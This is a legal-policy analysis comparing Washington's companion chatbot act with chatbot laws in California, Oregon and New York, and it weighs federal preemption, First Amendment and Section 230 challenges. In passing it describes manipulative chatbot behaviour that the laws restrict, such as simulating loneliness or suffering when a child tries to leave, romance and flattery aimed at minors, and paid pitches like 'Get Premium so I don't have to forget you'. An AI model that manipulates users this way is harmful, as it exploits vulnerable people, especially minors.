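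Representative Callan prefiled the Washington bill eleven weeks after Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, California's first companion chatbot law. The December draft used SB 243's "reasonable person" condition for the "not human" notice. But the draft's three-part test for a companion chatbot (memory, emotional questions and personal dialogue) resembled the one in California's AB 1064, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) has nearly the same test. By March, Washington's legislators had instead adopted most of SB 243's definition and dropped its condition on the notice.

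Washington also copied the exclusions for video games and voice devices almost word for word, along with the rule that a company without a crisis protocol can't offer a companion chatbot.

The rules for minors differ most on sexual content. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) required reasonable measures only against "visual material" of sexually explicit conduct and against "directly stating" that a minor should engage in it. A chatbot could write an explicit scene for a 13-year-old without breaking that rule. Washington's rule covers explicit text and "suggestive dialogue" too. SB 243 also doesn't ban manipulative engagement techniques, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out, and it doesn't mention eating disorders.

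Washington left out several of California's requirements. SB 243 required operators to remind known minors to take a break every three hours, and it still requires a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. It also requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods" and, from July 2027, to send their yearly count of crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data. Washington operators will publish their counts on their own websites, so anyone comparing companies will have to collect the numbers from each site.

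The most important California provision missing from Washington's law concerns damages. Under California's SB 243, anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A subscriber who paid $120 for an app without its advertised crisis protocol could get at most $360 plus fees in Washington, but could seek at least $1,000 in California. A California family could also seek the cost of hospital treatment if it could prove that the violation caused the injury, whereas Washington's Consumer Protection Act excludes such costs.

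### Oregon covers fewer chatbots

Oregon enacted *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) a week after Ferguson signed the Act, and both laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Oregon kept the three-part test that Washington abandoned, and its law covers only systems that meet all three parts. This leaves open the loophole that worried Jon Pincus. Luna's founders could probably avoid the law by stopping Luna from asking unprompted questions about feelings. OpenAI would also have a stronger argument against being covered in Oregon than in Washington, because Oregon's definition requires a system "designed to simulate" a relationship.

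Oregon exempts all stand-alone voice assistants, even those that remember users and offer them emotional support. It also exempts software that operates solely for education, without requiring, as Washington does, that the software be narrowly tailored.

Oregon's law is stricter than Washington's in some ways for the products it does cover. Its rules for minors apply when the operator "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. A user's remark about eighth grade would probably be enough to trigger them. In Washington, a company could argue that it suspected the user's age but didn't know it. Gluck considers Oregon's standard the broadest in the three states' original laws.

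Oregon also restricts rewards meant to keep minors talking. A badge for chatting ten days in a row could break that rule, but Washington's list doesn't include such badges, and they may not involve an emotional relationship. Oregon's rule on romance is less clear because it lists simulated romantic interest among statements that would lead a reasonable person to think the chatbot is human. An operator could argue that flirting by a clearly labeled chatbot misleads nobody, though the legislature probably meant to restrict it.

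Oregon's SB 1546 lets individuals sue over a loss of money or property "or other injury in fact" and recover at least $1,000 per violation. It does not itself give the attorney general an enforcement role, so failing to give a required notice may go unpunished if nobody is injured and no other Oregon law applies.

### Adam's Law

California's second law, SB 1119, officially named Adam's Law, goes much further than its first. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote both, said the issue felt personal after the death of Adam Raine, according to Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*. The Senate approved the final text 39 to 0, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, with other child-safety bills that included limits on social media (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

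An operator in California must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong explain that operators will determine age through another California law, which requires phone and computer operating systems to collect a user's age when someone sets up an account. A chatbot app must request that information, which it receives as one of four age brackets, and the company is then legally considered to know the user's age range. This is close to the "device-based protections" that Tee Sannon of the ACLU suggested for Washington.

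A website may receive no such signal. Its operator must then have reasonably determined that the user isn't a minor, which is the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The California attorney general's proposed rules would allow facial age estimates and government ID, but not a user's own statement. So a 14-year-old who enters 1990 as a birth year can get the adult version of a chatbot in Washington, but that entry alone wouldn't be enough under California's proposed rules. The device signal has a similar weakness because it depends on the age someone entered when setting up the phone.

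Few companies that sell to adults will choose the second option, because a company that skips age checks must apply the default settings for children to everyone it doesn't actually know is an adult. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), those settings turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations (with some exceptions on memory for users aged 16 and 17). They also limit use to one hour per session and two hours per day. The law therefore comes close to requiring age checks. A company that bars children avoids most of the other duties but still has to check ages.

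California's list of chatbot behaviors subject to "reasonable measures" has fourteen items, including romance, flattery and claims to have emotions. The item about spending money to maintain the relationship matches Washington's almost word for word, so one state probably borrowed from the other or both drew on the same source. But California's rule on secrecy is narrower. It covers hiding chatbot use and discouraging a child from sharing health or safety concerns, while Washington's covers withholding any "information" from parents. A chatbot that tells a gay teenager he can wait to come out is therefore less likely to break California's rule than Washington's.

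California's Adam's Law also requires risk assessments and independent audits. Audits are its most expensive requirement, and companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue don't need them until 2032. Washington's law doesn't require audits.

Adam's Law and Washington's law allow private lawsuits over different harms. If a chatbot encourages a girl to injure herself because its operator took no reasonable precautions, she could seek damages for the injury under Adam's Law but not under Washington's Consumer Protection Act. A boy who paid $10 so that his chatbot wouldn't forget him might have a small claim in Washington, but not under Adam's Law, where his financial loss would have to exceed $1,000.

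California's SB 1119 repeals SB 243's rules for known minors, apparently from January 1, 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until July 1. During those six months, California operators will have to determine users' ages but won't have to give children most of the protections that depend on those ages. Washington's rules for minors will be in force throughout that period.

### New York's two laws

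New York's first law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Its opening notice and three-hour reminders, set out in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026), closely resemble Washington's rule for adults. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day in New York, a point Washington's law leaves vague. New York's law also requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. It has no extra rules for minors.

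New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as Washington's. It applies to any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation and adapts its responses, even if the system can't sustain a relationship. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that an operator may offer only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. Adults who haven't gone through an age check must therefore get the restricted version. The operator can accept a user's claim to be a minor but not a claim to be an adult. It must also offer at least one age-check method that doesn't use government ID or that keeps the user anonymous.

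New York's list restricts much more ordinary conversation than Washington's does. A chatbot can't present "personal opinions" to a minor, so "I like your second paragraph best" could be a violation. It also can't suggest that it is a fictional human character, which seems to rule out a student rehearsing with a chatbot as Juliet. New York has no exclusion for games or schools, and its ban isn't limited to "reasonable measures", so a single bad reply is riskier for a company there.

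One provision of New York's law could make a chatbot less safe by barring it from using information about a minor's mental health from any earlier session. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul described this as a ban on keeping such information, but the text restricts using it. A chatbot that learned on Monday that a girl was suicidal apparently couldn't use that information on Tuesday to ask how she was. California avoids this problem by letting chatbots remember what they need to keep a child safe.

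Jim Steyer, who heads Common Sense Media, thinks New York now has the country's strongest law on children's AI safety (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Gluck told Levy that several of the law's categories were broad or undefined, and that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Both descriptions seem right, but New York's attorney general can at least write rules to clarify the terms, which nobody can do under Washington's Act.

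### The four states side by side

The table includes both California laws and both New York laws. "Minors" and "children" both mean people under 18.

| | Washington | California | Oregon | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Can sustain a relationship across interactions | Same, and can meet social needs | Designed to simulate a relationship through memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | 2025 law: similar to Oregon. 2026 law: any generative AI with ongoing, adaptive responses |
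| When notice is due | At the start and every three hours; hourly for minors | If a reasonable person would be misled; periodically for children from July 2027 | If a reasonable person would think it human; every three hours for minors | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours |
| Who gets minors' protections | Known minors; all users of chatbots directed to minors | Children identified by age checks, or everyone | Users the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors | Everyone not shown to be an adult |
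| Rules for minors | Reasonable measures against sexual content and manipulative techniques | From July 2027: 14 restricted behaviors, time limits, memory off by default | Reasonable measures against sexual content, romance, guilt and engagement rewards | 12 banned features |
| Crisis protocol | Reasonable detection methods, including for eating disorders; referral | Evidence-based methods; referral; extra steps for children in imminent danger from July 2027 | Evidence-based methods; 988 referral; further intervention | Reasonable efforts to detect; referral |
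| Reporting | Protocol and yearly referral count on website and in app | Protocol on website; yearly report to the state from July 2027 | Protocol and yearly referral count on website | No yearly count in the 2026 law |
| Who can sue | Attorney general; people who lose money or property | SB 243: people with injury in fact. SB 1119: public prosecutors; harmed children or their parents | People with a financial loss or other injury in fact | 2026 law: attorney general |
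| Damages and penalties | Actual damages, which a judge may increase up to a cap; state penalties up to $7,500 per violation | SB 243: at least $1,000 per violation. SB 1119: actual damages; penalties up to $5,000 per child, or $15,000 if intentional | At least $1,000 per violation | 2026 law: penalties up to $25,000 per violation |
| Effective date | January 1, 2027 | SB 243: January 1, 2026. SB 1119: January 1, 2027, mostly from July 1 | January 1, 2027 | November 5, 2025; January 1, 2027 |

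BakerHostetler wrote on Mondaq that Washington had "the strongest protections for both the general population and minors". That was reasonable in spring 2026, but California and New York now have stronger protections for minors. None of the four states clearly bans the "one more thing" hint, which kept people chatting longest in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues.

### Will companies follow the strictest state everywhere?

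Operators will probably apply Washington's stricter rules in other states where doing so is easy. Gluck expects some to show Washington's hourly notice to all users, because that is simpler than running two schedules. Showing the notice in other states would take almost no extra work.

Age checks are also likely to spread. OpenAI and Character.ai already try to identify minors nationwide. California's law could strengthen Washington's. If device makers send California's age signal in every state, companies that receive it will find it hard to claim in Washington that they didn't know a user was 15.

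Companies are less likely to apply the more restrictive rules outside the states that require them. A two-hour daily limit reduces use, which many companies rely on to attract investors and advertisers. New York's ban on opinions would make a chatbot duller, and it applies only to users who are physically in the state. A company that knows roughly where its users are can apply such limits only where they are required. A small company may still prefer one version for everybody, because maintaining several costs more than losing some use.

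Padilla told Tech Policy Press that California can "set standards that can impact what's going on throughout the rest of the country". Gluck told Levy that California's and New York's approaches could both become models for other states when legislatures reconvene in 2027.

### Twelve states, and probably still twelve

Washington was the third state to enact a companion chatbot law, after New York and California, and the first in 2026. In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) counted eleven states with such laws by June, and Hawaii became the twelfth. On September 1, Tobey and colleagues listed twelve states: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington.

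Adam's Law and New York's second law came later, but both states were already on the list. There are therefore probably still twelve states on it in December 2026, with at least fourteen laws among them. Tobey and colleagues also count eight states with laws about mental health chatbots. Rhode Island is in both groups, so nineteen states have at least one of the two kinds of law.

Some of the twelve states are stricter than Washington on coverage or age. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, whether or not it can sustain a relationship. Colorado requires companies to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, and Georgia requires this in some cases. Connecticut bars companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably engage in certain harmful interactions. But Tobey and colleagues found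 that Washington went furthest on stopping chatbots from claiming to be human, because its duty protects adults as well as minors.

### Did Google help write Washington's law?

NPR's September 2026 investigation, *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, raised the question of how much state chatbot legislation came from the companies it regulates. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined a group of similar bills from six states, including Hawaii and Arizona. Washington doesn't appear to be one of them.

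Bills in Hawaii and Arizona narrowly defined which children would get extra protection. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and Arizona's applied only to an "account holder who is a minor". Jai Jaisimha, who had testified for Washington's bill, called such wording a "technical loophole" because a company could ignore strong signs that a user without an account was a child. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also objected to the provisions, but for different reasons.

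Washington's record contains little sign that Google influenced the drafting. Ferguson's office requested the bill, and much of its language clearly comes from other states' laws and bills. Legislators kept the enforcement section that CCIA, Google's trade association, had criticized, and removed the exemption for general-purpose AI models, which a company like Google would have had reason to keep.

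The best reason for suspicion is the word "knows", which leaves a loophole in Washington's law like the one Jaisimha criticized. But the word was already in the governor's December draft, and SB 243 uses it too. Later deleting the broad definition of "knows" did help companies, and it is unclear who asked for the change.

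## Could federal action or the courts block the law?

No federal statute overrides the Act, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have sued to stop it. President Trump's 2025 executive order on state AI laws can't cancel the Act, though federal officials can use the order to pressure the state. The First Amendment is a more serious threat, especially to the limits on what a chatbot may say to minors.

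### What the executive order does

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025, almost three weeks before Representative Callan prefiled the House version. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 different sets of state rules. He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state laws. States with laws identified in the evaluation would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, and other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

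None of this preempts a state law. Under the Constitution, state law gives way to federal statutes and to regulations that agencies issue with authority from Congress. An executive order only instructs the president's own officials. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), as writing that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Butler opposes the administration's policy, but the order supports his point. Trump told officials to sue states and to draft a bill for Congress, which would be unnecessary if he could void the laws himself.

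When Trump signed the order, his AI adviser, David Sacks, said the administration would not push back on state laws about children's safety, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs executive order to combat state AI regulation*. The order's written exception is much narrower. Under Section 8, the draft bill for Congress must not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, but the sections on lawsuits, the Commerce list and broadband money have no such exception. The task force could therefore sue over the Act's rules for minors without departing from the order.

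The Act's three-hour notice and crisis protocol also protect adults. These requirements aren't clearly child-safety rules, so they have less political protection than the rules for minors.

### Has the administration targeted Washington?

There is no public sign that the Commerce Department or the task force has named the Act. Commerce's evaluation was due on March 11, 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Ferguson signed the Act 13 days later, so an evaluation published on time could not have listed it as an existing law. It is unclear whether Commerce published the evaluation.

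The Justice Department launched the task force on January 9, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* reports. In April the department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The law firm Proskauer thought this was the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The department's announcement did not mention the task force, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court ruled. The federal complaint there was that the state was forcing ideology into AI products, which would be hard to say of a notice that a chatbot isn't human. (In November the department created another AI task force, which coordinates its criminal and civil enforcement, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates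 new task force to police AI misuse*. That is a separate body.)

The task force could also argue that the Act interferes with interstate commerce, one of the grounds listed in the order. That argument looks weak because the Act applies only to chatbots offered to users in Washington, and in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost.

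Trump's order told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI systems alter truthful answers. On July 1 the commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a draft statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the draft describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado had already repealed that law, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

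Even if the commission is right about Colorado, its theory applies poorly to Washington's Act. The notice makes chatbots more truthful. The theory comes closest to applying to the duty to prevent descriptions of how to commit self-harm, because those descriptions can be accurate. But a chatbot doesn't deceive users by declining to give them instructions.

### The threat to broadband money

Washington could lose federal broadband money even if no court rules against the law. Congress set aside $42 billion in 2021 to bring internet service to places without it, and roughly $21 billion remained after the first round of state proposals, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). The order's condition covers only "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks, such as teaching digital skills.

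In September the federal agency that runs the program invited new construction proposals but put off its guidance on other uses. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that states were still waiting for that guidance at the end of the month. Washington therefore can't yet tell how much money it could lose. If the agency withheld money, the state could argue that Congress never attached a condition about AI laws to the funding. Trump's order applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which leaves room for that argument.

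Louisiana legislators stopped work on AI bills after the White House threatened the state's federal broadband funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*. Repealing Washington's law, which passed by wide margins, would be much harder than dropping a bill.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could preempt the Act by statute but has not done so. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026) reported that Congress was still stalled on AI regulation in June 2026 while states passed their own laws. That month, two House members released a draft bill that would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The ban probably would not have covered the Act, which regulates how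 finished chatbots interact with their users.

Meanwhile, the White House was offering a trade in which Congress would block state AI laws and in return pass federal measures on children's online safety, digital replicas of people, and age verification, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws* (Stan, 2026). This deal could threaten Washington's law more than a narrow bill on AI development would, because Congress could argue that a new federal child-safety law made state ones unnecessary.

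The leading bill by late November was the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D). Broadband Breakfast describes it as barring new state obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve state protections for minors, general consumer law, and rules for companies that deploy AI. Nearly all of Washington's Act fits within those exceptions. OpenAI, which both develops and operates ChatGPT, might argue that publishing a crisis protocol and a yearly referral count counts as risk transparency, but the Act imposes that duty on OpenAI because it offers a chatbot to the public.

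Trahan proposed on November 19 that the bill set only minimum standards, so that more protective state laws would remain in force. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes that version more likely. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

Other bills deal with chatbots and children directly. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Whether such a law would displace Washington's would depend on whether Congress set a minimum standard that states could exceed or a single national rule.

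### Is a chatbot's output speech?

A company that sued under the First Amendment would first have to show that the Act restricts or compels speech. In the best-known ruling on chatbots, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that Character.ai's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The case settled before she or an appeals court could decide the question, and a Florida trial judge's ruling doesn't bind courts in Washington.

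The companies' best argument is that people have a right to read what a chatbot writes, just as they have a right to read a pamphlet without knowing who wrote it. The Supreme Court gave video games full First Amendment protection in 2011. Engineers also make choices about how a model talks, somewhat as an editor does. The state can reply that no person chose or even saw the particular sentence that a chatbot sends to a child. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt, suggesting that constitutional protection might weaken when an AI tool, rather than a person, decides what content to remove.

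Courts will probably find that users' rights give at least some protection to what chatbots say, because otherwise a state could forbid chatbots from criticizing its governor. How much protection is harder to determine, and it is likely to differ from one part of the Act to another.

### Required notices and referrals

The usual test for required business disclosures comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisement. A state may make a business give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and isn't unduly burdensome. A notice that a chatbot is not human is clearly factual.

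The 1985 case concerned misleading advertising, while Washington requires the notice even when nobody would be misled. That difference probably doesn't matter, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 2019 that a required disclosure can serve aims other than preventing deception. In that case, it let the city of Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers about federal guidelines on radiation.

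Companies have a better case against the repeated reminders. A conversation with a fictional character is not an advertisement, and an hourly reminder interrupts the fiction. A company could cite the labeling experiment, in which almost everyone already knew they had talked to AI, to question whether the interruption achieves anything. In a suit over Minnesota's warnings on social media, NetChoice (2026), a trade group for social media companies, argues that a state can't make a speaker dilute its own expression with the government's preferred message.

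NetChoice has won with this argument before. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that required social media companies to tell minors about their platforms' effects on health, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the judge applied strict scrutiny. That test requires the state to prove that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would work. The case is now on appeal. Similar laws in California and New York faced lawsuits in autumn 2026, according to Bilyk's *No 1st Amend exception for CA* (2026) and Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

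Washington's notice is much less vulnerable to a court challenge than Colorado's because it is undisputed that a chatbot isn't human, whereas scientists disagree about how social media affects health. Washington's notice would be similarly vulnerable if it warned that companion chatbots cause depression.

The crisis referral differs slightly because it makes a company mention someone else's service. In 2018 the Supreme Court sided with pregnancy centers that California had ordered to tell clients about state-funded abortions, partly because that information wasn't about the centers' own services. A company could make the same argument against having to refer users to the 988 hotline. But the court also stressed how controversial abortion is, and few people object to telling a suicidal person where to get help. The duty to detect suicidal talk regulates a company's conduct more than its speech.

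Opponents could cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) to object to the duty to publish the suicide protocol and the referral count. In that case, the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism. Those reports forced companies to take positions on divisive topics, while publishing a suicide protocol and a referral count does not.

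### What a chatbot may say to minors

The ban on manipulative engagement techniques is the part of the Act most likely to fail in court. Several of its examples depend on what the chatbot says, and courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that states' power to protect children doesn't include "a free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed".

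The court also rejected California's evidence because the studies showed only a correlation between violent games and aggression, not causation. Washington has a similar weakness, since its evidence that companion chatbots harm minors is limited. That evidence may be enough for a legislature, but it might not satisfy a judge applying strict scrutiny.

More recent decisions about social media also favor the companies. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against platform features that companies know can be harmful, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). The judge found that the law prohibited too much protected speech. DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026) reports that another judge blocked Virginia's daily time limits for minors two months later. Washington's law has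 no time limits, so the Virginia ruling is a bigger problem for California than for Washington.

The state's strongest reply is that the Act restricts the tactics a company uses to keep customers, not the ideas a chatbot can express. The Act doesn't limit how much a chatbot can discuss loneliness with a 14-year-old, but it requires the operator to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating loneliness when the child tries to leave. The Ninth Circuit has been somewhat receptive to this kind of distinction. It held that NetChoice had failed to show that algorithmic social media feeds are protected expression, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*. But a chatbot's sentences look much more like speech than a feed's arrangement of posts does.

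Some of the eight examples would be easier for the state to defend than others. "Get Premium so I don't have to forget you" is a sales pitch, and courts give states more room to regulate commercial speech, especially if it misleads. A false claim that the chatbot will suffer if the child logs off is also close to deception. Romance and praise are harder to defend. A love story can be valuable to a 16-year-old, and the Act has no exception for fiction.

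The rule on sexual content has firmer legal support. Since 1968 the Supreme Court has let states keep minors from sexual material that adults have a right to see. That precedent covers much of what the Act calls "sexually explicit", but "suggestive dialogue" is broader and could include mild flirtation in a teen romance. A company could also argue that the phrase is too vague for it to know what to prevent.

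The duty to prevent content encouraging or describing self-harm also covers adult users. Minnesota's Supreme Court considered a similar problem in 2014, when it heard the case of William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse who had posed online as a suicidal woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. The court struck the words "advises" and "encourages" from the state's suicide law because they covered too much speech, but it kept the ban on assisting suicide. On that reasoning, a rule against giving a suicidal person instructions is more likely to survive a challenge than a rule against general encouragement. Washington can point out that its rule only requires reasonable measures in a commercial product and carries no prison sentence.

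### Age checks after *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

In June 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify that users are adults. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a law to survive than strict scrutiny, because minors have no right to that material and the law burdened adults only incidentally.

Companies would argue that this reasoning doesn't extend to chatbots. Most ChatGPT conversations are about homework, recipes and other things minors have a right to discuss, so requiring identification first would burden a lot of lawful speech. That is a strong argument against a broad age-check mandate, but Washington's Act has no such mandate. A company would have to argue that the legal risk leaves it no practical choice but to check ages. The state should win that argument, since an operator can comply without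 learning anyone's age.

California and New York are more exposed because their new laws come close to requiring age checks. The Supreme Court's other recent action helps them only a little. In August 2025, the Court let Mississippi enforce age verification on social media while a lawsuit continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

### Does Section 230 cover chatbots?

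Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people post. It overrides inconsistent state laws, so a company could use it as a defense against claims under the Act. The protection covers only information from "another" provider, and a company counts as a provider itself if it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information.

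A chatbot composes sentences that no other person wrote, though a company could argue under Section 230 that it only rearranges what other people wrote in its training data and responds to what the user typed. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that AI that writes poetry goes beyond what Section 230 protects. Character.ai might have a slightly better argument than OpenAI because its users design many of the characters. If a user writes an introduction in which a character begs people not to leave, those exact words come from the user, but the model still generates the replies that follow. Character.ai's motion to dismiss the Garcia case relied on the First Amendment and did not invoke Section 230.

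Even a court that accepted the defense would probably apply it only to the limits on output, because the notice is the operator's own statement and the crisis protocol is its own procedure. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after a high-speed crash killed their sons, because the claim concerned the product's design, not anyone's posts.

### Has anyone challenged a state chatbot law?

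No challenge to any state's companion chatbot law appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026. Tobey and colleagues noted that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force by September, so companies have had the opportunity to sue. They may have held back because the early laws cost little to comply with. New York's second law and California's Adam's Law are stricter and give companies more reason to sue.

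The closest case in 2026 is xAI's suit against a Minnesota law that bans AI tools for making fake nude images. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect and almost three months after the governor signed it. The judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited so long, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on free speech. xAI appealed the same day.

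A company that sued over Washington's Act now would have waited more than eight months and would have less than four weeks left before January 1. A judge in Seattle wouldn't have to follow the Minnesota decision but could easily find the delay just as damaging. The company could still sue later, or raise the First Amendment as a defense if the attorney general sued it first. Under *Moody*, it could get a rule struck down in all its applications only by showing that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones, which is difficult for a law that covers such different products.

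### What would survive a partial defeat?

Section 8 of the Act says that if a court holds any provision invalid, or invalid as applied to some person or circumstance, the rest stays in force (Washington State Legislature). Washington courts treat such a clause as good evidence that legislators would have passed the remainder on its own, though they also check whether the remainder still makes sense. Here it mostly would, because the duties work separately:

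| If a court struck down | What would remain |
|---|---|
| The repeated reminders | The opening notice and the rule against claims to be human |
| "Suggestive dialogue" | The rule on sexually explicit content |
| The example about romance | The other seven examples and the general ban on manipulative techniques |
| The whole ban on manipulative techniques | Both notices, the rule on sexual content and the crisis protocol |
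| "Encouraging" self-harm | The rule against instructions, plus detection and referral |
| The definition of a companion chatbot | Nothing that anyone could enforce |

The opening notice and the detection and referral duties are the most likely to survive, followed by the publication duty and the rule on sexually explicit content. A court could also block a provision for only some products. For example, it could hold that the ban on manipulative techniques can't apply to interactive fiction but can apply to an app marketed to teenagers as a friend.

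Every duty in the Act applies only to companion chatbots, so the definition of that term is the one part the Act can't work without, even with a severability clause. If a judge found the definition's phrase "able to sustain a relationship" too vague to enforce, none of the Act's duties would apply. A judge would more likely interpret the phrase narrowly than strike it down, since Character.ai and Replika fit it on any reading.
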